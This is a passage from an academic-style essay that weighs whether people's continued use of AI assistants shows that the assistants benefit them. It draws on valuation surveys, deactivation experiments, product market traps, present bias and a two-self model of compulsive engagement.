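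The averages hide large differences between people. The agent based on people's choices was more accurate for 46% of them, the agent based on their instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent, which is not clearly better than guessing. A defender can fairly reply that participants never saw how the agents performed, so they had no chance to learn.

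The experiment is good evidence that a developer can learn about people's preferences from what they do, including preferences they would find hard to put into words. It offers much less support for the claim that choice is the best evidence of benefit. Ellis and Huang scored the agents against people's later choices, so they showed that earlier choices predict later ones, but they did not measure whether anyone's life went better. The lotteries also had stated odds and prizes, whereas nobody can tell the lonely man how likely he is to lose a friendship because of how he spends his evenings.

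Ellis and Huang suggest studying situations in which what people say differs from what they do, for instance because they give too much weight to the present. The woman who can't cut back is in that situation, since she would ask for less while her record would suggest she wants more. In the experiment, when instructions and past behaviour led to different predictions, an agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang think this fits known differences in how the companies train their models. A developer may therefore influence whether a user's words or past behaviour count for more, even without intending to.

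#### The record of technology panics

Defenders of heavy use can also point out how often outsiders have misjudged new pastimes. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a 1941 study by the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who examined hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Preston wrote that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Eighteenth-century critics had worried about addiction to novels, and later generations about television and then online games. Orben adds that such fears tend to focus on groups with little power, such as children, immigrants or women, while the critics seem to consider themselves immune.

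Brown (2025), who writes about sex and technology for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, recalls telling readers in an earlier article to calm down about sex robots, because things would be all right even if the robots arrived. FIRE draws the same lesson from the complaints that followed Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion.

Preston's study is a useful warning because she had data and still described a popular entertainment in the language of alcoholism. But people may have stopped worrying about radio without establishing that it was harmless, and a list of panics leaves out the worries that proved right, such as those about cigarettes. Many of the fears on the list also concerned children, whose choices the objection doesn't cover. Orben complains that researchers start from scratch with each new technology and produce answers too late to be useful. That is a reason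 to measure effects better and earlier, but it gives little support to the idea that continued use can settle whether a technology is harmful.

### Whose decision it is

Mill also holds that nobody may forbid an adult to live as they choose when only their own good is at stake, and this would apply even if a questionnaire could measure their welfare perfectly. He allows others to advise them, even when they don't want advice. An assistant that bluntly told the lonely man to ring his brother would therefore have Mill's approval. A developer's decision to secretly make the assistant duller after the second hour would be much harder to defend on Mill's terms.

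The economist Robert Sugden defends free choice without claiming that people choose well. In a 2021 essay on his book *The Community of Advantage*, he gives the example of Annie, who would like to marry her old friend Bill. Bill would rather stay friends, but he would marry her sooner than lose her to Charlie, who is going to propose to her. So Bill proposes too, and Annie accepts him. Bill likes this outcome less than one in which nobody marries. If liberty means that each person's preferences about their own life prevail, Bill's liberty has suffered. Sugden thinks this is absurd, because everyone was free to propose, accept or refuse. In his view, people's freedom depends on the procedure by which they reach an outcome, and we can judge that procedure without ranking the outcomes or asking about anyone's motives.

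For assistants, this means asking whether users can start, stop and switch as they like, and letting them decide what to use the assistant for. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends putting opportunity before welfare.

Sugden's argument also challenges a popular compromise, in which a developer gives people what they "really" want. Altman said in August 2025 that treating adults as adults would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want" (TechRadar, *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*). Sugden finds the same idea in the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want policy to make people better off by their own standards and infer from health statistics that smokers must be making a mistake. He replies that a man who smokes forty cigarettes a day may know he is harming himself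 and feel no inclination to stop. To call his smoking an error by his own standards, one would need to show that he sees it as an error.

This reply works better for some users than for others. The lonely man enjoys his evenings and doesn't want to change them, so he is in much the same position as the contented smoker. The woman who keeps trying to cut back has already said that she regards her use as a mistake, and she has every opportunity to leave, but that opportunity has not been enough. *Taking psychology seriously* makes a related criticism of Sugden, arguing that to feel in control of their actions, people need capabilities of agency as well as opportunities.

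Sugden's argument also works better against regulators than against developers. In an earlier paper, Sugden says he is addressing citizens who might reach agreements that benefit them all, and a developer is one of the parties to such an agreement. A bar that refuses someone a tenth drink takes away nobody's liberty, provided there are other bars. A company that trains a more candid assistant, and tells people so, likewise leaves them free to go elsewhere. Users have a stronger complaint if every major company adopts the same target, or if a company changes the product without telling them. According to Nolan, some GPT-4o users worried that OpenAI was doing the latter by routing them to GPT-5 "without consent or notification".

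### Evidence without authority, and authority without evidence

Refuting the claim that choice is the best evidence of benefit does not refute the claim that the decision belongs to the user, or vice versa. Suppose a student keeps using an AI assistant. An exam taken without it is better evidence of what he has learned than his continued use of it. If learning is part of his welfare, the exam measures that part better than his choices do. But he could accept the result and still prefer to have his weekends free, and the exam has no bearing on whether he is entitled to make that trade.

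Suppose, by contrast, that the programmer's employer tells her to use the assistant less because her colleagues can't maintain the code it writes. She has no right to overrule the employer, and Mill's principle doesn't protect her, since her use of the assistant makes other people's work harder. Her wish to keep using it may still be excellent evidence that it makes her own working day better.

Whether people can easily stop using the assistant matters to both claims. If someone can't stop, their continued use is weak evidence that they benefit, and it is doubtful that a developer respects their decision by letting the use continue. The woman who can't cut back might ask the assistant to stop talking to her at midnight and then demand at one in the morning that it carry on. These decisions conflict, so a developer who wants to respect her decision still has to choose which one to follow.

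The optional mode that Anderson and colleagues propose largely avoids the objection that it takes decisions away from users, because users switch it on themselves and can overrule its advice. The company would still need evidence that the mode improves their lives. Such evidence would not be enough to justify a hidden penalty on long conversations, because even if a trial proved that the penalty helped people like the lonely man, he could still object that nobody had asked him.

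## What people would accept to give up AI assistants, and what happens when they do

Someone who opens a free assistant every day shows only that they value it at more than nothing. Economists measure how much more by offering people money to stop. The smallest payment a person would take to give something up is their willingness to accept. Other researchers pay people to stay away from a product and then measure how their lives change. If continued choice is good evidence of benefit, as the revealed-preference objection holds, users who would turn down large sums to give up an assistant should be worse off when they lose it.

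### A random price for a month without AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed American adults who already used AI tools, 1,491 in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a stated sum. Each person was offered one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

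One answer reveals little about one person, since someone who refuses $20 might accept $25 or hold out for $1,000. But chance decided who saw which sum, so the people who saw $20 should resemble those who saw $200, and the share refusing at each price describes users as a group. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these shares, using a logit model in which the probability that a user accepts *p* dollars is

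1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β ln *p*))).

α reflects how readily users accept offers in general, and β reflects how fast acceptance rises with the amount offered. The median willingness to accept is the amount that half of users would take, and it equals e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the refusal curve, calculated by adding up the share of users who would still refuse at each dollar step from $0 to $500. For March 2026, the median was about $11 and the mean was $124.50.

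To get a national total, they multiplied the mean by an estimated 115.33 million adult users and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year.

They call this consumer surplus, the value users get from AI tools beyond what they pay. It is about twelve times the $14.2 billion they cite as worldwide consumer revenue from such tools. Their figure for July 2025 was $116 billion, with a mean of $98. *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page by co-author Nguyen, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. The rise since March came from new users, since the average valuation fell slightly.

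### The minority behind the average

Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for about $11, which is far below the mean. But 12% of respondents refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 to the mean (0.12 × $500), almost half of it.

The rest of the curve is just as lopsided. The published mean and median together imply that β is about 0.41, which gives these shares:

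| Offer for a month without AI | Share of users who would refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 17% |

On this curve, the three in ten users who would refuse $100 account for more than nine-tenths of the mean. The half below the median account for about $1 of it. The curve is approximate and probably exaggerates the top end, since it has 17% of users refusing $500 when the survey found 12%. But the calculation caps each user's valuation at $500, and a freelancer who earns a living with an assistant might want thousands. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore think their total may be too low.

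The size of the sum matters to the objection because it shows how large a mistake a critic has to attribute to the user. If a woman would stop using an assistant for $11 a month, her daily visits reveal only a mild preference, and an overlooked drawback worth $12 a month to her would be enough to make her worse off with it. A man who refuses $500 might be wrong too, but only if he is overlooking much larger drawbacks or his answer reflects something other than benefit. The case for trusting choice is therefore strong for a minority of users and rather weak for most of them.

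### Frequent users ask for more

How often people used AI predicted their valuation better than anything else the survey measured. With the other characteristics held constant, regular users had a median valuation $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users. Using AI for work added $9.10, and having a paid subscription added only $2.90.

Heavy users would, on average, demand more money to stop using AI. This favours the objection, because it suggests that they don't just drift into long sessions they would hardly miss. A crude penalty on hours would count against many of the people who believe they would lose most by stopping. People who used AI for chat, relationships, reflection or role play also gave somewhat higher valuations, though the evidence for that link is weaker. The lonely divorced man from the earlier examples might well refuse a large sum to give up his assistant.

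But a compulsive user would probably also use AI often and name a high price. The study lists "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise among the things it leaves out, and these would particularly affect two of the earlier examples. The student who does his coursework with an assistant might refuse $100 in term time because he needs to hand in an essay. The woman who can't cut back might refuse because she dreads the first evening without the assistant, or she might gladly take $1 as an excuse to stop. Her low price would then understate how strongly she is drawn to it, and neither answer would measure how the sessions affect her.

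The offers were also hypothetical, so nobody received money or lost access, and people can be casual about sums they will never see. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) compared answers to similar questions with choices by people who had to give up Facebook for a period to get the money, and found broadly consistent results. That makes the AI figures more credible as measures of what people would choose, but users could still misjudge what a month without AI would be like, even if the payments were real.

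The question covered all AI tools at once, so the answers don't show how hard it is to leave any one of them. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, and valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers suggest the first result may mean that the average user can replace one tool with another. This supports the premise that switching is easy, at least for people with no attachment to a particular model.

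### Two weeks without ChatGPT

If regular users would want to be paid to stop using AI assistants, one might expect stopping to hurt them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a deactivation experiment, in which randomly chosen users give up a product for a time. They recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and used it for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. The comparison group took the one-day break so that fewer people would drop out and the two groups would have more similar expectations.

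A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants answered questionnaires before, during and at the end of the fortnight, and short daily surveys about their mood, company and work. Most used AI mainly to get things done. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations participants shared.

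Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the comparison group. This is a small effect, enough to move a person from the middle of the loneliness scale to about the 46th percentile. People in the two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. They did not spend significantly more or less time working. In written answers about their social lives, 42% described improvements, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed results. Some had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of ChatGPT.

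The second premise of the objection is that people learn from repeated use what they get from an assistant. This result is evidence against that premise for one kind of effect. Asking an assistant for a recipe is quick and satisfying, and nothing in the answer reminds the user that she might have rung her sister instead. She could do this hundreds of times without learning that it leaves her with less company. But some participants may have known they were seeing less of other people and thought the convenience was worth it. In that case they had learned the effect and disagreed with anyone who would put company first.

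#### No change in general well-being

Giving up AI for two weeks had no significant effect on participants' emotional state or on broader measures of psychological well-being. A defender of the objection can fairly take this as evidence that the assistant wasn't making their lives worse overall, while a critic can take it as evidence that the assistant wasn't worth much to them. Neither inference is secure, because Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller change in either direction. The fall in loneliness is itself well below 0.3 (*p* = 0.028), which is a reason to want a second trial before relying on it heavily.

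The trial somewhat weakens the third premise, that choice is better evidence of benefit than any measure a developer could apply. A standard loneliness questionnaire detected an effect that no record of visits could have shown. But that effect is an average across several hundred people and doesn't show which of them would do better with less AI, whereas each user's choice at least concerns that user. And because the overall measures didn't change, the trial is consistent with the view that the assistant is worth having all things considered.

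It also has less to do with the lonely man than its title might suggest. Most of these participants had been using AI for tasks, which the trial suggests can replace small occasions for talking to people. Someone who talks to the assistant in the evening would lose that conversation as well, and might end the fortnight lonelier.

#### Hours and years of use

Participants who spent longer with AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, and the estimated difference was almost exactly zero. But loneliness fell more among those with older ChatGPT accounts.

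Daily hours of use did not predict who would become less lonely, which counts against a crude penalty on hours. This agrees with surveys that have found no simple link between the amount of use and well-being. But it doesn't support the second premise, and the finding about account age makes that premise harder to defend. Longer-standing users benefited more from the break, whereas they should have benefited least if experience had taught people how the assistant affected them and those who were worse off had tended to leave. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assistant may become a bigger part of people's routines over the years, so that more changes when they stop using it. However, joining early was not random, and early users may differ from later ones in other ways that affect how they respond.

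#### The users who would not stop

To join the trial, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. On the curve fitted to the valuation survey, about a quarter of AI users would refuse that amount. Those users account for most of the mean valuation of $124.50, and so for most of the valuation study's $172 billion. Because the trial excluded people like them, it can't show whether they would be better or worse off without AI.

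The exclusion weakens such a trial as evidence against the objection. The objection is most convincing for people who would turn down a lot of money, and they may be right about what the assistant does for them. But a trial that requires everyone to agree to a modest payment may also miss most of the people who find stopping hardest. Researchers could reach more of both groups by offering larger sums, but not people who won't stop at any price.

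In the two-week group, 86% of participants completed the final survey, against 74% of the comparison group. This difference could bias the results if lonelier or happier people were more likely to drop out of one group, but estimates that adjust for dropout were similar. About a fifth of the two-week participants who finished had broken the rules at some point or said they had, which would tend to make the measured effects smaller than the effects of stopping completely. OpenAI paid for part of the participants' compensation through a grant but had no role in the design or analysis.

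#### Going back

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 participants answered another survey. The two-week group was still less lonely than the comparison group, now by 0.16 standard deviations. They also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, differences that had not been significant when the break ended.

They also said they were using AI less. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. People may have believed they had changed a habit when they hadn't. That would support defenders of revealed preference, who think we should watch what people do and discount what they say. However, the records covered only ChatGPT, while the questions were about AI use in general, so people may have cut back on other assistants. ChatGPT use also varied so much from person to person that the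 comparison could have missed a real reduction.

The return to ChatGPT gives a defender of the objection a stronger argument. These participants had recently lived both with and without it. If they went back to about the same use as before, that choice was better informed than their earlier one, as the second premise requires. I think this is the best evidence for the objection in the experiment, but it depends on whether people could tell what the break had done. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, a change that researchers needed hundreds of questionnaires to detect and that the person affected may not notice. And if use really did return to normal, it is puzzling that the benefit lasted. Perhaps people kept up the contacts they had renewed, or perhaps the follow-up result is partly luck.

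### The Facebook precedent

An older trial of a different product, Facebook, tests more directly what people learn from time away. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had randomly chosen users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2018. They also measured how much people valued the site.

People who left Facebook for four weeks spent more time with family and friends, and also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their subjective well-being rose. Afterwards, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group, and the change persisted. They also valued it less than they would have without the break. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus.

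This is a problem for the second premise. By 2018 many people had been on Facebook for years, which should have been long enough to learn what it did for them, yet a month away changed what they thought it was worth. They had probably learned mostly about Facebook itself. Until someone paid them to leave, they had little chance to find out what their evenings would be like without it. The value people put on Facebook after such a break is closer to considered approval, because they have some experience of the alternative.

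Another possible explanation for the lower valuation is that the break weakened a habit. A man who gives up sugar in his tea for a month may stop wanting it without discovering any mistake. In that case the earlier valuation accurately measured an earlier taste, and it is not obvious which taste a developer should respect. The rise in well-being suggests that the change was for the better, at least to a hedonist. Someone who thinks knowledge is part of a good life would weigh that gain against the lost news.

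The Facebook result may not apply to AI assistants. A social network in 2018 and an assistant in 2026 do different things for people, and Zhao and colleagues did not find the general rise in well-being or a clear drop in recorded use afterwards. The Facebook result is still a reason for caution about using the price people ask as a measure of well-being. Facebook users would also have asked for money to leave, and economists had used such sums to estimate that free online services produce large gains in well-being. Asking AI users to state a price before and after a month without an assistant would show whether the $124.50 figure still holds afterwards.

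### Using a product because everyone else does

Besides the doubts that users may be mistaken or unable to stop, there is another that applies even to people who know exactly what they are doing. Suppose a student would rate her term at 10 if nobody at her university used TikTok. Now that everyone else does, she would rate it at 4 if she stays off, because she misses the jokes and the plans, and at 6 if she joins. She joins, and she would want to be paid to leave. But joining regains only 2 of the 6 points she lost when everyone else joined, so she would be happier if the app had never existed.

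*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a product market trap and describes an experiment that looked for one among more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate an app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When students were told that the other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate, the averages fell to $39 and $37. Finally, the researchers asked about deactivating the app for every participant at the university, including the student answering. The average user would pay $24 for this to happen with TikTok and $6 with Instagram. The answers involved real money because the researchers would later carry out some of the offers.

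People who didn't use the apps were willing to pay even more than users. Only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without Maps, which has no social side. The most common reason users gave for staying on an app they wished would go away was fear of missing out.

The evidence is strong for these students, though not perfectly consistent. 60% of TikTok users placed a negative monetary value on its existence, but when asked directly, only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. The journal version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), concludes more generally that the standard measure of consumer surplus is wrong in such cases because it assumes everyone else's use stays the same.

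That applies to the $172 billion, because the AI survey asked each user about giving up AI while others kept it, and then added up the answers. If some people use AI only to keep up with others, the sum would overstate what they gain from its existence. The Zhao trial has the same limitation, since it took AI away from scattered individuals while their friends and colleagues kept it.

However, a trap does not refute the revealed-preference objection for an individual user. Given that her friends are on TikTok, the student is better off joining them, and a developer who pushed her out would leave her with a 4 when she could have a 6. But her choice to join doesn't show that her life is better than it would have been if the product had never existed. The premise about leaving also needs qualifying, because although she can easily close her account, she stays partly to avoid a loss that the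 product's spread created.

### Keeping up at work and at school

For most people, an assistant can answer a question whether or not their friends use it, so for private use AI looks more like Maps than TikTok. A trap is more likely at work. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 software developers in five countries by the technology company Adaptavist. To meet their organisation's expectations, 52% said they used AI more than necessary, 47% said their employers judged them on how much they used it rather than on the quality of their work, and 37% feared losing their jobs if they didn't use it. Younger workers seem to feel this pressure particularly. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a report by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, 45% of entry-level and early-career workers reported pressure to use AI.

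Log-ins are poor evidence of benefit for these people. A developer who runs needless queries to satisfy a manager may refuse $500 to go without AI for a month because he could lose his job. His valuation would be sincere and would count towards consumer surplus, even though he values his salary rather than the AI. Nearly half the respondents in the valuation study used AI for work, and nobody knows how much of their willingness to accept comes from this kind of pressure.

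But a manager's pressure to use AI differs from the kind of trap TikTok creates. The manager could be mistaken about AI and drop the rule tomorrow, and the developer might still choose to use it for some tasks. Workers would be trapped if they had to use AI because their colleagues did. Suppose that everyone on a team writes code a third faster and the deadlines shorten to match. No one can stop using AI on their own, and the team may be more tired and no better paid. Even then, customers may get better software sooner, whereas people who don't use TikTok don't seem to benefit from others using it. The surveys don't show whether workers would prefer that nobody had the tools.

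The evidence of a race is better in education. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) studied parents' demand for unrestricted AI tools for their teenagers' schooling. They measured how much parents would pay for a three-month premium subscription, depending on the share of other teenagers using such tools (BFI, *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students*, 2025). Parents would pay over 60% more when that share was 80% than when it was 20%. Telling parents about the risks made them more likely to support a ban but hardly reduced what they would pay.

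Many of these parents seem to want to buy the product if others have it, but to prefer that nobody have it. The students said something similar about TikTok. The parents were choosing for teenagers, whom the objection leaves out, but an adult student deciding whether to use an assistant for coursework faces similar pressure if the rest of the class already uses one. Testing whether the programmer from the earlier examples is in the same position would mean asking her how much she would accept to give up AI for a month on her own, and then how much she would accept, or pay, for her whole team and its competitors to give it up too.

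## When a user's own choices conflict

Suppose that at noon on Monday, the woman who can't cut back sets her assistant to lock at midnight. At midnight she removes the lock and talks until one. On Tuesday she sets it again. She made her first two choices freely, and both concern the same hour. If choices show what is good for people, removing the lock shows that the extra hour was good for her, and setting it shows that it wasn't.

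Economists often explain such reversals by present bias, a tendency to give anything that happens later a reduced weight β. Say the extra hour is worth 6 to her while it lasts, the tiredness it causes the next day is worth −8, and β is 0.6. At noon both the conversation and the tiredness lie ahead, so the hour is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.6 × 8 = −1.2 and she sets the lock. At midnight β applies only to the tiredness, so the hour is worth 6 − 0.6 × 8 = +1.2 and she removes the lock, although her tastes haven't changed. Many economists would drop β and score the hour at 6 − 8 = −2, which supports the choice she made at noon.

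### Ranking options only where her choices agree

One could try to remove the conflict by describing her options in more detail, as Dowding did with the dinner guest's apples. "An hour's talk chosen at midnight" would then be a different option from "an hour's talk chosen at noon", and she could consistently want one and not the other. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, explain why this doesn't help anyone who has to act on her behalf. A developer who decides for her can only provide an hour's talk chosen by the developer. If the chooser and the time are part of the option, she has never faced that option, and neither of her decisions shows whether she would want it.

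They therefore separate what a person gets from the conditions under which the person chooses, which they call ancillary conditions. Examples are the time, the default setting and the order of a list. A feature belongs to the option if it would stay the same when somebody else chose, as the color of a car would.

Some choices only appear to conflict. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the experience, so loneliness should presumably count too. If the woman sets the lock with ordinary nights in mind and removes it only on bad ones, she is choosing differently in different circumstances.

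For the conflicts that remain, their rule ranks one option above another only if, under all the conditions that count, the person never picks the second when the first is available. Suppose she could stop at midnight, talk until one or talk until four. At noon she ranks them in that order. At midnight she most wants to talk until one, but would still rather stop than talk until four. Both rankings put talking until four last, so the rule does too. It doesn't rank stopping at midnight against talking until one.

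Bernheim and Rangel prove that rankings of this kind are never cyclic, provided the choices cover every finite set of options. They also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes contradicting a choice. This rule gives the same answers as ordinary revealed preference when a person's choices are consistent. The lonely man, who never sets a limit and enjoys his evenings, would therefore count as preferring them.

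The same approach turns a single price into a range. If the woman would pay $5 at noon to have the lock hold, but would want $20 at midnight to put up with it, then paying her more than $20 clearly compensates her for losing the hour, and charging her more than $5 for the lock clearly makes her worse off. Amounts in between are ambiguous. Surveying her willingness to accept only once will produce a single figure, which may depend on the time of day.

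### Deciding which choices to discard

A range is not enough for a product, because the lock must either hold or open at midnight. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to narrow the ranking by discarding choices people make when they misunderstand their options. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This behavior doesn't show that the visitors prefer to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options when making it and chooses differently when they understand them.

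To discard the woman's midnight decision on these grounds, a developer would need evidence of what she believed when she made it. She may have thought it was 11.40 when it was 1.20, or expected to feel fine the next day when her record shows that she never does. Asking her a couple of questions at the time could establish either. But if she knows exactly how tired she will be and wants to talk anyway, she hasn't misunderstood anything, and her decision still counts.

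Her noon decision could be mistaken too. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive. Similarly, a woman who has just had lunch with colleagues may set the lock without remembering what midnight in an empty flat is like. Bernheim and Rangel note that people could defend the choice made at either moment. Someone choosing in advance is less exposed to temptation, but may also think about the reward too abstractly to appreciate it.

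The user cannot settle the conflict by choosing which of her choices should count, because she has to make that choice at a particular time. If she makes it at noon, she is again deciding from a distance, and the dispute was about whether decisions from a distance are the better guide. Asking her when she would like to choose raises the same problem, because she has to answer that question at a particular time too.

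Counting her choices won't resolve the conflict either. She might set the lock once a day but decide to send another message thirty times a night, so following the majority would favour her late-night choices. A developer could also change the result by giving her more occasions to decide.

When a user's choices conflict, somebody else has to judge which ones are good evidence. Bernheim and Rangel keep this judgement narrow. They want analysts to discard a choice only if the person failed to process information, to show whether the conclusion depends on discarding it, and to rely on the person's other choices. For example, an analyst could check whether a user who stayed up late knew the time, without deciding that sleep matters more than company.

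The judgement is much broader in cases of self-control. Bernheim and Rangel say in a footnote that an analyst might also consider impairments that stop people from doing what they want. But an analyst who says that the woman failed at midnight to do what she wanted has already decided that she wanted the lock. The evidence for that has to come from outside the two choices, such as what she says about them or research on how cues trigger drug use.

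### Whether a consistent preference lies underneath

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They object that it relies on the idea of a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each of us, whose wishes our psychology distorts, and that no psychological theory supports this idea.

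Their main thought experiment concerns Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. The experiment gives him Einstein's intelligence, complete information and Gandhi's self-control, but leaves his feelings unchanged. He now knows everything about how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may still not settle whether health or enjoyment matters more. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, so a choice that varies with the display need not be an error.

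In an older experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money. The difference looks irrational, but the choices don't show whether the higher figure is too high or the lower one too low. Asking people what they would accept to give up an AI assistant resembles the selling version, so it might also produce higher figures.

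Daniel Hausman replied that we can often identify an error without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can reasonably infer that he would rather have the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally have regretted an earlier decision to bring too little money for it. Joe may therefore give different answers in the two places if someone asks which preference is really his.

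This is a good argument against assuming that every conflict has a hidden solution. It is weaker where a person's judgement stays the same and only her conduct changes. A developer could ask the woman about the lock at noon and again at midnight. If at midnight she says company matters more to her than sleep, she is like Joe, and there may be no fact about which she really prefers. If she says she ought to stop but carries on, both her answers support the lock. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two conflicting systems may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit.

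Bernheim and Rangel can also reply that their basic ranking doesn't need an inner agent, since it uses only choices and accepts gaps where they conflict. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) has since answered Sugden's criticisms and set out limitations of Sugden's alternative, which puts opportunity first. But a ranking with gaps doesn't settle what a developer should do at midnight. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could fill the gaps by adjusting inconsistent preferences to fit a model, without claiming to have found what people truly want. On that basis, a company could honour locks set at noon as a convention that users know about.

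Conflicting choices are a problem for the revealed-preference objection's premise that continued choice is the best evidence of benefit. Heutel (2024), in *Behavioral economics and the evidential defense of welfare economics*, argues that inconsistencies cast doubt on the use of preferences as evidence of welfare, and that treating preferences as evidence doesn't justify first purifying them of those inconsistencies. A defender who counts only some of a user's conflicting choices, such as those made at midnight, therefore needs to justify that selection.

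### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens when a platform sincerely tries to benefit users whose own choices conflict, but can see only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

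We can first apply their idea to a simple conversation. Each message takes time the woman could otherwise spend on something worth 1 to her. The first four messages are worth 3 each and the rest are worth nothing. Her net gain is 12 − 4 = 8 after four messages, 12 − 12 = 0 after twelve, and 12 − 20 = −8 after twenty. She would do best to stop after four, so the model must include some reason why she continues.

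Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having an impulsive part and a deliberating part. If an item appeals to the impulsive part, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call the probability of this, *p*, moreishness. The deliberating part decides whether to leave only when an item lacks that appeal. It gains an average of *v* from each item while its interest lasts, but gives up *W*, the value of the outside option, for every item. After each item, its interest continues with probability *q* and otherwise ends for the session.

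The worthwhile part of a session therefore lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

The deliberating part also decides whether to open the product at all, and doesn't if the expected benefit is negative.

With *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.75, the worthwhile part averages four messages, as in the simple example. Now suppose that *p* is 0.8, and that the developer tests two changes. One makes the conversation interesting for longer, and the other makes it harder to break off:

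| Version | *q* | *p* | Average messages | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | +4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.8 | 12 | +12 |
| Harder to break off | 0.75 | 0.89 | 12 | 0 |

Both changes lengthen the average session by half, but one triples the user's benefit, while the other, which makes the conversation harder to break off, reduces it to zero. A developer who looked only at session length couldn't tell them apart. If the developer made the conversation even harder to break off, the user would stop opening the assistant and her use would fall suddenly to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the most use leaves the user with no net benefit.

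Moreishness isn't always bad, because whatever makes a reply hard to resist may also make it better. Suppose that as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, *v* rises steadily from 3 towards 4. The benefit then climbs from 8 to 9 as *p* reaches 0.5, and falls after that because the overruns grow faster than the value. Use keeps growing until *p* is about 0.92, where sessions average nearly 16 messages and the benefit is again zero. More engagement is therefore good for her only until *p* reaches 0.5.

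The model gives the revealed-preference objection some support. If the woman judges her average session correctly and still opens the assistant, her sessions must on average be worth at least as much to her as the alternatives. But some nights can still go very badly. In the original version, if the worthwhile part always lasts four messages, about one session in 36 runs to twenty messages or more, even though the average benefit is +4. An average benefit of at least zero is also a low standard, because a developer could meet it while taking away nearly everything she gained.

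The model assumes, however, that the deliberating part's preferences are her real ones, and Infante and colleagues would ask why. The total of −8 for twenty messages counts the last sixteen as worth nothing. If each gave her 1.5 in pleasure, the total would be 12 + 24 − 20 = +16. Whether late messages bring any pleasure is a question for psychology, since people can want things they hardly enjoy.

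### From feeds to assistants

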